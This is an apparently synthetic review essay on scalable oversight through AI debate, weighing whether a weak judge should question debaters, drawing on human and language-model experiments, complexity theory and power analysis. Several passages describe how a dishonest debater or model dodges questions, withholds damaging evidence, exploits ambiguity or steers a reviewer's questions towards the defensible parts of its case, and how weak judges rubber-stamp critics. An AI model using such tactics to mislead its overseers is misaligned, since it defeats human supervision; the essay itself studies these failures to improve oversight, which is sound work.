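# Language model judges that question debaters

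## The case for letting the judge ask questions

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides which answer is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the original design, in which the judge reads the exchange and then names a winner. The design relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater who says something false should lose to an opponent who can show that it is false. The case for a judge who takes part begins with trials of debate in which the refutations did not convince the judge.

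### Debaters who would not be pinned down

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people in place of models. The questions were short physics puzzles of the kind that intelligent readers get wrong. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water and then melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

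In the early sessions the two debaters exchanged free text, and the dishonest debater could often decline to engage. Some ignored the honest debater's questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were badly specified. In one exchange the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The opponent asked what "density varying" meant, then added another question to change the subject. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the dishonest debater often steered the discussion away from the weak part of their argument.

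A judge who can speak can repeat a question and hold a non-answer against the debater who gave it, so letting the judge ask questions seems like the obvious remedy. But when the OpenAI team replaced its crowdworkers with better judges who could interact with the debaters, the debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The finding is informal, from a team that was moving away from statistical comparisons towards quick rounds of testing and fixing, but it is a direct report on debates in which judges could interact.

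The team then made the debate recursive. The debaters pick one disputed claim, the next round deals only with that claim, and so on until the judge has something narrow to decide, and that decision settles the whole debate. This exposed a new problem with ambiguity. In 250 characters about unfamiliar concepts, a dishonest debater could always claim to have meant whatever was convenient. So the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies cannot confer. A dishonest debater must now either settle every detail of the false argument in advance, which gives the honest side a fixed target, or risk contradictory answers that the honest side can quote to the judge. Barnes and colleagues thought this helped in practice.

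The remedy therefore consists of questions, but the debaters ask them, and the judge reads only the extracts a debater chooses to show.

### Human judges who questioned the debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at New York University got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the judge had a regular turn in the conversation. They recruited 19 people, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, to argue and judge hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted, which software checked were genuine. The debaters' advantage over the judge came from this information gap rather than from better reasoning.

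After the opening statements the judge spoke first in every round. In up to 750 characters a judge could ask questions, explain how the debate looked so far, or demand that one side prove a particular point. The judge also stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and then either continued for another round or stopped. The scoring rule was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Under this rule judges do best by reporting what they believe, and another round is worth having only if they expect to learn enough from it to cover the charge of 0.05. A judge who declares 50% at the outset and stops scores −1.

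Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the total amount of argument was equal. As in debate, the judge questioned the consultant and decided when to stop.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
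| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The difference in accuracy is statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.04). Debates were 68% as long as consultancies. Michael and colleagues put the highest attainable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some of the questions were arguable, so debate came within nine points of that maximum. After an average of four rounds with an expert who had read the story, judges in consultancies scored worse than if they had flipped a coin.

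The researchers read the sessions that judges got wrong and tagged the causes. In 52% of the failed consultancies (about 13 of 25, inferred from their percentages), the judge did not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A consultant will not volunteer a passage from the story that they know is damaging, and with no opponent present, only the judge's questions can reveal it. Careful questioning worked in some sessions, but Michael and colleagues expect it to work less often as the body of evidence grows and experts get better at hiding things.

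Judges in this study asked questions in both debate and consultancy, so the ten-point difference measures the effect of adding an opponent rather than the effect of questioning. If anything, the consultancy errors show how often attentive people fail when they have only their own questions to rely on. Later work has supported the value of an opponent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessing claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Experiments that Khan and colleagues published in 2024, with language models as judges, also support this.

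A good question is also wasted on a debater who can't answer it well. Michael and colleagues repeated both conditions with GPT-4 as the debater and people still judging, and found no significant difference in accuracy, which was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. Judges complained that it was hard to get the model to produce new quotations, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotations. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much more capable, so these figures matter less than the general point.

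The argument that the judge's questions helped is based on a comparison between studies. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues ran human debates on questions from the same collection, and debate did not significantly improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues list three differences that might explain why their debates went better. The earlier debates ended after one or two turns, so debaters hardly had to defend what they said. The earlier judges also had 90 seconds to skim the story, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. Finally, the earlier judges could not ask the debaters anything.

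Michael and colleagues suspect that the judge's questions, the long debates and the unseen story all mattered, and they say that questioning "likely" made debates more useful to the judge. But they didn't test long debates about an unseen story without the judge's questions, and the two projects chose the questions to be debated a little differently, so the judge's questioning could account for most of the improvement or for none of it.

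Supporters do have a plausible account of how questions would help. A judge who asks questions and states a probability each round shows the debaters where doubt remains, so they can spend their limited space on it. The judge can also insist that every claim gets a reply, or warn that a proven lie will lose the debate. Michael and colleagues add that in real use a person's question may be ambiguous, and the debaters need some way to find out what that person meant. These reasons are sensible, but they are all ones that a competent human judge would give, and they assume that the judge knows what to ask.

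### The Anthropic agenda and the judge it tested

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and New York University planned to use this design with language models, according to a progress update (Anthropic, 2023). The debaters and judge would share a single dialogue with no recursion or imposed structure. The experimenters would train the judge on questions whose answers they know, while the debaters would learn by arguing against copies of themselves. The norms of debate are supposed to emerge as the judge and debaters learn together. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides on the same programme, Bowman also describes an unstructured dialogue and notes that the judge may decline to give a confident verdict if neither side makes a compelling case. This option matters because a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that nobody can find the flaw in it, and a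 judge who had to choose might reward that.

The first experiments used versions of Claude 2 in every role, on two-choice questions about stories that the judge could not read. The team trained the debaters and judge in parallel and tested them on 500 held-out questions. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% at step 25 and 77.7% at step 50. A baseline "blind" judge, which saw the question and the two answers but no arguments, stayed at about 67% throughout, well above chance. The arguments' contribution was therefore the judge's margin over this baseline, which grew from about 6 points to nearly 11.

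None of this tested a judge who asks questions. Each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's, and the judge read both and chose. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds, so the team left further rounds, and possibly a part for the judge, until later. According to Bowman's slides, too, the work started with one long argument from each debater "rather than interaction". The accuracy figures sometimes appear alongside the description of the agenda, but they do not come from the shared dialogue. They show that a model can learn to judge better by reading. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) counts this work among earlier attempts at debate training that showed no significant gain in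 judge accuracy.

### What questions add in theory

Complexity theory gives a more precise account of how much asking questions helps the judge, but it idealises both the judge and the speakers. It treats the judge as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question it must settle, and it assumes the speakers have unlimited computing power. We can then ask which problems the judge can settle with their help.

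A judge who hears one statement from a single speaker and asks no questions can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough for the judge to check. A filled-in sudoku grid is a proof of this kind. Many claims have no known short proof, such as a claim about the exact number of primes below some enormous bound. That number can be found faster than by testing every number in turn, but even the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits in the bound.

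Letting the judge ask questions helps only if the speaker can't predict them. A speaker with unlimited computing power can work out every predictable question in advance, write down the whole conversation and hand it over as one long proof, so the judge can settle only problems in NP. A judge who asks random questions can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly everyone believes that this class is far larger than NP. This theorem, IP = PSPACE, is the starting point of *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). The questions need not be clever or secret, because Goldwasser and Sipser showed that a judge loses essentially nothing by drawing them at random in full view of the speaker.

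Irving and colleagues showed that two rival debaters bring the judge to PSPACE as well, and their judge does nothing but read. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she can say some x such that, whatever y Bob replies, the judge H still sides with her:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula, and a polynomial number of rounds gives PSPACE.

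Their prime-counting example shows why the judge doesn't need to speak. Alice states how many primes are below 2ⁿ and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about n steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and check whether that number is prime.

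Without Bob, the judge could choose a half by tossing a coin. If Alice always confines her lie to one half, the judge follows it with probability ½ at each step and reaches it at the end with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is tiny when n is large. Protocols with one speaker solve this problem by restating the count in terms of polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a lie anywhere makes the answer to almost every random question wrong. With Bob, the judge needs neither polynomials nor random questions, because Bob knows which half contains the lie.

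| Who speaks | What the judge does | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | Reads | NP |
| One speaker | Asks predictable questions | NP |
| One speaker | Asks random questions | PSPACE |
| Two rivals | Reads | PSPACE |
| Two rivals who can cross-examine separate copies of each other | Reads | NEXP |

The last row is the theoretical counterpart of the OpenAI team's remedy. NEXP is an even larger class, containing problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Here too, the debaters ask the questions.

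In theory, then, a judge needs to ask questions when there is one speaker but not when there are two. This is a fairly serious problem for any theoretical defense of the interactive judge. But the result for two rivals assumes that both play optimally, and Irving and colleagues themselves say that these arguments are "analogies only". Chen and colleagues add that debate needs debaters of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of whom is truthful. Real debaters fall short of this. In 46% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. A judge who asked for that evidence would be doing the honest debater's job, and the answer might well change the verdict. This seems the best argument for questions when there are two debaters, though no theorem covers it and it depends on a weaker judge noticing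 what a stronger debater overlooked.

The result for a single speaker, IP = PSPACE, applies only to computations that can be written out in full. The problems that matter for oversight tend to include steps that only human judgment can settle, or that depend on looking something up. The result for debate carries over to these problems, but IP = PSPACE does not. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single prover can cover all such computations. If the outcome depends on every one of a great many human judgments, the judge would have to check them all.

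They partly overcome this by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of those judgments is wrong. The judge then needs to check only a sample of the judgments. In their most efficient protocol of this kind, which is secure against provers with limited computing power, the number of judgments to check grows in proportion to 1/ε and does not depend on how many the full computation contains. It is reasonable to want robustness from any procedure that relies on fallible people, but a given task may not have it.

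### Answers that steer later questions

A language model questioning a debater will read the last answer and ask about something in it, as a person would, rather than choose its questions at random. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examines the problem this creates when a limited reviewer questions a powerful model. The model's answers influence what the reviewer asks next, so a dishonest model can steer the questioning towards the parts of its case that hold up.

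In one worked example, a model claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts, meaning that J separate requirements all hold. If the reviewer picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. There is no such guarantee if the reviewer instead follows up on whatever looked odd in the previous answer.

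Their reply is to mix the two kinds of question. With a probability λ, fixed before the round begins, the reviewer asks a random reference question, and otherwise follows the conversation. The model sees only the question and cannot tell which kind it is. If a reference question exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, and the reviewer carries out the check correctly with probability at least c, then a false claim survives the round with probability at most

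1 − cλρ

even if the conversational questions catch nothing at all. Every passed check adds to a running total of evidence, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the total crosses a threshold chosen in advance.

The guarantee holds whatever strategy the model uses, but it can require a very large number of checks. For a schedule with 100 requirements, where one question in five is random and the reviewer checks correctly nine times in ten, Zhang and colleagues calculate that it takes 1,663 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a faulty schedule down to 5%. With only random questions it still takes 332. It would be quicker to go through all 100 requirements once. The method is worthwhile when a single random question has a good chance of exposing an error, as with a claimed product of two matrices, where a standard random test catches a false answer at least half of the time. In their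 example, five such checks are enough. Most disputes between debaters are more like the schedule, and many lack a complete list of requirements to draw questions from.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model did the questioning, without the random checks that their theorems require. One model gave an answer and defended it, and another could accept it, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 101 of 151 correct initial answers unchanged, and only 7 of 47 wrong ones. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted a smaller share of Sonnet's correct answers (25%) than of its wrong ones (32%). One possible explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that the questioning model lacked the knowledge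 to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger questioner, did better against GPT-5.5 on the same test, accepting 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

Of the work described so far, these simulations come closest to a weak model questioning a strong one, but they have a single speaker and no comparison with a judge who merely reads the same argument. Zhang and colleagues concede that their analysis leaves open whether dialogue adds anything to a static presentation of the same evidence. They propose testing this with human reviewers. Some reviewers would get a fixed, indexed body of evidence, while others would have to request items from it. Both groups would have equal time and the same tools, and the difference in their accuracy would show the value of being able to ask.

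## The case for a judge who only reads

The opponent in a debate already has the job of asking hard questions. The opponent has seen the evidence, usually knows which claims are false, and loses if the judge believes them. A weaker judge knows less about the evidence and is less able to guess where a lie might be. The opponent could therefore have raised any question worth asking sooner and more precisely, so the judge would do better to concentrate on reading. The complexity results also support this, since a judge with two optimal debaters doesn't need to ask questions.

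Questions also have drawbacks. When each turn has a word limit, a debater who answers the judge has fewer words left to address the other side's argument, so a poor question can displace a good rebuttal. The debate also takes longer, because the judge has to read the unfinished transcript and write a question before it can continue. Two equally able judges will ask different questions and get different debates, so the verdict depends partly on which questions the judge happened to think of. A question shows an honest debater where doubt remains, but it also shows a dishonest one which gap to cover and which gaps the judge has not noticed.

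### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debates with and without a judge's questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using both people and language models as judges. They took hard comprehension questions from the collection that Michael and colleagues used. Again, only the debaters could read the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Each question came with the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had rated the most tempting.

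Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, without seeing what the other was writing. Transcripts were limited to 900 words, which allowed 150 words per round for each debater or 300 per round for a lone consultant. Software again checked the quotations, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. In the interactive version, the judge could write a message after each of the first two rounds to ask for clarification, pick out a sub-problem or question one side. Both debaters saw these messages.

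The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the end of 2023, and used best-of-16 sampling. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 candidate arguments. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story either, estimated how likely each was to persuade the judge, and only the highest-scoring argument entered the transcript.

The model judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest of these and as capable as the debaters, so the main results involve an information gap but no capability gap. The team selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how well they agreed with the others and explained their verdicts. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 test questions.

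| What the judge had to go on | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between no help and full access.

Other results from the same experiments support the view that an opponent asks better questions than the judge. Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength. More persuasive debaters gained more from being on the correct side, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, where only the judge asks questions, accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. Unlike an opponent in a debate, the judge does not get better at questioning as the speaker improves.

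The team also read the sessions that human judges got wrong. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues had found the same problem with human consultants. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none. The absence of contrary evidence is more informative in a debate, because an opponent would have quoted a damaging passage if the story contained one.

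The best reason to let the judge ask questions is still that opponents miss things. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, often leaving out a passage that would have settled the debate.

### The same debates with questions added

Questions did not help the human judges, whose accuracy was identical in the two versions of debate. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are still unsure about.

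Debate beat consultancy both when the human judge only read (p = 0.001) and when the judge also asked questions (p = 0.048). In the read-only version of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a person then read the exchange and gave the verdict. The weaker statistical result in the interactive version could mean that people question a lone consultant better than GPT-4-Turbo does, which would fit the theory that questions matter when there is only one speaker. But this is only a guess, because Khan and colleagues saw no significant differences between the read-only and interactive versions.

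Khan and colleagues also tested language models as interactive judges, but describe those runs only in an appendix. GPT-4-Turbo acted as the judge during debates on 400 test questions. Each model judge then read the finished transcripts and chose answers. All of them were less accurate than on ordinary debates, though the paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart.

This is direct evidence against having a language model ask questions, but its scope is limited. The judges all read the same interactive transcripts, so if GPT-4-Turbo's questions produced poor debates, they would have lowered every judge's accuracy, and the agreement between judges adds little evidence. When GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the verdict, the questions in the transcript reflected what GPT-4-Turbo was uncertain about, not what GPT-3.5-Turbo was uncertain about. GPT-4-Turbo, the only model that asked questions, was also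 as capable as the debaters. Khan and colleagues did not test a weaker model asking its own questions, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise strong AI systems accurately with weaker overseers.

The appendices also show that a judge's messages can reveal which answer the judge favours. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the transcripts from the human trials, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely on the interactive debates, and they think this is probably because it could see what the human judge had written. They had noticed that judges in Michael and colleagues' debates often wrote things like "I'm leaning towards A", and they deleted the judge's last message before using those debates as training data. The debaters can read these hints too. Best-of-16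 sampling may already exploit them a little, since it selects the argument that looks most persuasive given the transcript so far. The experiment doesn't show that dishonest debaters gained from this, but training debaters to win would reward them for finding such hints.

Interactive debates also took more computation and time. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues had each model judge every debate twice, with the answers swapped. For an ordinary debate, they could relabel the finished transcript. In an interactive debate, the judge often refers to the debaters by name or by the letter of their answer, so they had to run the whole debate twice. People also had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round.

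A judge who only reads can instead use spare computing power to judge the same transcript several times and take a majority vote. With three votes, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in debate rose by about 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of its errors. A judge can both ask questions and vote, but if only a few extra calls to the judge are possible, the evidence for using them on votes is stronger than the evidence for using them on questions.

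### The Qwen3.5 pilot

Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported a similar result in a single sentence. Some earlier experiments had let the judge ask questions between rounds, but the team found "no significant accuracy effect" from this in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They therefore left questions out of their main experiments for simplicity.

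The paper and its appendices don't give the pilot's number of problems, the size of the difference or a margin of error. The sentence about the pilot appears in a description of consultancy, so the judge may have questioned one speaker, two speakers, or one in some runs and two in others. The paper also doesn't make clear which model asked the questions. In the main experiments Qwen3.5-122B debated and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged, but the pilot may have assigned the roles differently. An earlier post by Elasky and Nakasako, from February 2026, covers different models and doesn't mention questions from the judge.

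Elsewhere in the paper, Elasky and colleagues report that debate brought no significant benefit over consultancy for two of their pairs of models on nearly a thousand programming problems. They calculated that they could reliably have detected only differences of at least about 3.3 points for one pair and 4.6 for the other, on a score that averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. They therefore read these results as ruling out a benefit larger than 3 to 5 points, not as showing that there was none. The pilot should be read the same way, and if it was smaller than the main experiments, as preliminary runs usually are, an even larger benefit could have gone undetected.

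In the February post's experiments on programming problems, reading a debate between two models changed 21% of the verdicts that a weak judge had given after seeing only their solutions, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. These figures are poor evidence against debate in general, and even weaker evidence against letting the judge prolong it with questions. According to the later paper, debate led judges to accept wrong solutions in those experiments because the benchmark's tests and specifications often disagreed, so a solution could satisfy the specification and still fail the tests.

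### How large an effect these experiments could have missed

Questions may make a real difference even if a study finds no significant one. The size of the difference a study could miss depends mainly on the number of debates.

Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time. An experimenter runs 400 debates in which the judge asks questions and 400 in which it only reads, with different test questions in the two arms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

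n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

debates, where p is the judge's accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the power of the experiment. With p = 0.75 and n = 400, d comes to 0.086. The experiment would detect a true gain of 8.6 points four times out of five, and would miss smaller gains more often. Because the formula divides by the square of d, small effects require far larger experiments. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 3,270 debates in each arm.

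An experimenter can get by with fewer by using the same test questions in both arms. Some are so easy that the judge gets them right either way, and some so hard that it gets them wrong either way. These have no effect on the comparison, but when the arms use different test questions, one arm may get more of the easy ones by chance. With the same test questions in both arms, what matters is the share s on which the two verdicts differ, and the number needed is about

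n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / d²

| Design | Smallest gain detectable with 400 debates per arm | Debates per arm needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Different test questions | 8.6 points | 3,270 |
| Same test questions, verdicts differ on 20% | 6.2 points | 1,740 |
| Same test questions, verdicts differ on 10% | 4.4 points | 860 |

The shares of 10% and 20% are illustrative but realistic. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, adding rebuttal speeches to a debate changed between 1% and 13% of the verdicts, depending on the models, and adding a consultant's defence to a bare answer changed between 9% and 35%. A judge's questions could change a share towards the upper end of these ranges, because the debaters write new arguments in reply, and a language model usually writes something different on a second run even when nothing has changed. Researchers could reduce this noise by running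 the first round once, copying it, and letting the judge ask a question in only one copy.

After an experiment, a confidence interval is a better guide than a power calculation to what the result excludes. With 400 debates in each arm and accuracy near 75%, the 95% interval extends about 6 points on either side of the observed difference. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did worse with questions, so a true gain of more than 6 points from GPT-4-Turbo's questions is unlikely in that setting. Both arms used the same 400 test questions, so a paired analysis would probably lower this limit.

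The human result is less conclusive than the word "identical" suggests. The 953 verdicts covered four procedures, about 238 each, and at 88% accuracy the interval again extends about 6 points each way. It should be a little wider, because this calculation treats the verdicts as independent when they come from only 47 test questions and 21 people. Khan and colleagues' data can't rule out a rise from 88% to 94%, which would halve the judges' errors, or an equally large fall.

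### Judges whom nobody had taught to ask

Supporters of questioning can also reply that these experiments tested the judge's skill at asking questions rather than the value of questioning. Khan and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo to act as an interactive judge, but nobody trained it to ask questions that lead to correct verdicts. If its questions were poor, they would not have improved the debates, and a judge trained to ask better ones might still benefit.

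Khan and colleagues made judges better readers with little effort. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates, each labelled with the correct answer, and it became as accurate as Claude 2.1 without fine-tuning. Putting up to four worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. They removed all of the judge's messages from these worked examples, so the model learned nothing from them about asking questions. Since reading improved so easily, it's reasonable to think questioning could improve too. However, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. Copying people's questions may therefore be a poor way to train a questioner, and rewarding questions that lead to correct verdicts may work better.

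A lack of skill is less likely to explain the human results. Khan and colleagues recruited people with strong general reasoning and gave them 24 practice questions, a quarter of them in interactive debates, showing the correct answer after each. These judges probably knew how to ask a sensible question, but they were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

The debaters may have been at fault instead. Khan and colleagues concluded that debaters, not judges, limited accuracy in the human trials, and while developing the experiment they saw debaters fail to engage with the interactive judge. In the final test, the debater with the correct answer had not addressed the judge's question in 5% of the failed debates. Only interactive debates can fail this way, so if they made up about half of the failures, the share among them was nearer 10%, which is still too small to explain most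 of the errors. Poor choice of quotations is a more likely explanation, because a debater who overlooks the best passage may overlook it again when the judge asks for more evidence. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4-Turbo and might answer the judge better, but they would also be better at finding the passage without being asked.

The appeal to training is also weak because training would help the passive judge too. A fair test would train one judge to question debaters and another only to read, with the same amount of data and computing power, and then compare them on new debates. Elasky and Nakasako list judge training among their next steps because they suspect that the judge's ability is what limits accuracy, but they do not propose training it to ask questions. For now, the available results favour having an untrained judge only read.

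## Whether a weak judge uses the answers it gets

Asking a good question helps only if the judge uses the answer well. After asking for evidence, a judge can check it, take the debater's word for it, or summarise both sides and choose whichever sounds better. Only checking offers much protection against a debater who lies well. The most detailed evidence on how weak language models handle what debaters tell them comes from debates in which the judge only read, so it mostly concerns arguments the judge was given rather than answers it requested.

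### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues left the judge's questions out of their main experiments after the pilot with Qwen3.5. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. Another copy of the same model, the critic, read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the problem and the whole solution, so it was less capable than the debaters but had the same information. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself, whereas Michael and colleagues assigned answers to their consultants.

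The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and must then produce a new grid exactly.

The team scored judges by macro-F1, which treats correct and incorrect solutions as two classes. For each class, precision P is the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are right, and recall R is the share of the solutions in that class that the judge labels correctly. Then

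F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. It penalises a judge that gives the same verdict every time. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that endorses everything is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it scores zero on the incorrect ones.

| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Difference in points |
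|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

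The three large gains are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen3.5-122B falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Debate helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges endorsed a wrong solution in 7 to 10 fewer cases per hundred than after consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. More text alone didn't have this effect. When the team added a second consultant with its own solution, Qwen3.5-35B judged no better than with one consultant, and Qwen3-4B judged worse.

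### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the pairings by arguing that a judge gains from a critic only if two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them.

The accuracy figures below are calculated from the error rates in Elasky and colleagues' appendix. Each range for checking covers the full format and a version without the later speeches.

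| Debaters and judge | Critic's accuracy | Judge's accuracy from the solution alone | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, critic present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 89% | 78% | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 91% | 76% | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 78% | 63% | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 80% | 83% | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 76% | 75% | 61–67% | 25–53% |

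To measure how often the judge did its own checking, the team had Claude Opus read transcripts and fill in a questionnaire about each verdict. A verdict counted as verified if the judge had done some checking itself, such as tracing the program on an input or building a counterexample. When the judge, gpt-oss-20B, saw only a solution or a consultant's defence, it did this in 67–82% of the verdicts reviewed. When a critic had also given an opinion, the rate fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly restated what the two participants had said.

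These rates are rough, and no human has checked the labels that Claude Opus gave. On the programming problems, each rate comes from 51 to 89 verdicts and has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. But the fall for gpt-oss-20B is too large for sampling error to explain.

Two transcripts from one programming problem show the difference. The task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, went through the examples in the problem statement and endorsed a faulty program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, while the program rejected only totals below n. The judge then traced a three-node case that neither debater had run, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 when the required total was lower, and rejected the solution.

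In the other transcript, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0, which is the kind of answer a judge should want if it asks for a failing input. The program printed 4 instead of 1, though the critic misreported the output as 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge could have confirmed the failure by following three lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table crediting the program with a special case for n = 0 that the code doesn't contain, and endorsed the solution with 99% confidence.

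Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both unsuccessful pairings also failed both conditions, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each condition matters. The gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than the judge working alone, so the judge would have gained nothing by copying it. More careful checking would have caught the n = 0 error, but nobody knows how many other verdicts it would have changed.

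### Checking or copying

The verification rates suggest that the successful judges test what the critic tells them, but an update in June 2026 makes this much less certain. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared the judge's recall when the critic was right with its recall when the critic was wrong.

| Debaters and judge | Recall, critic right | Recall, critic wrong |
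|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Qwen3.5-35B had seemed to check almost everything, but it did slightly worse than chance when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of debate probably comes from the critic being better at classifying solutions, with the judge "just rubber stamping" the result. Some of the drop in accuracy occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots.

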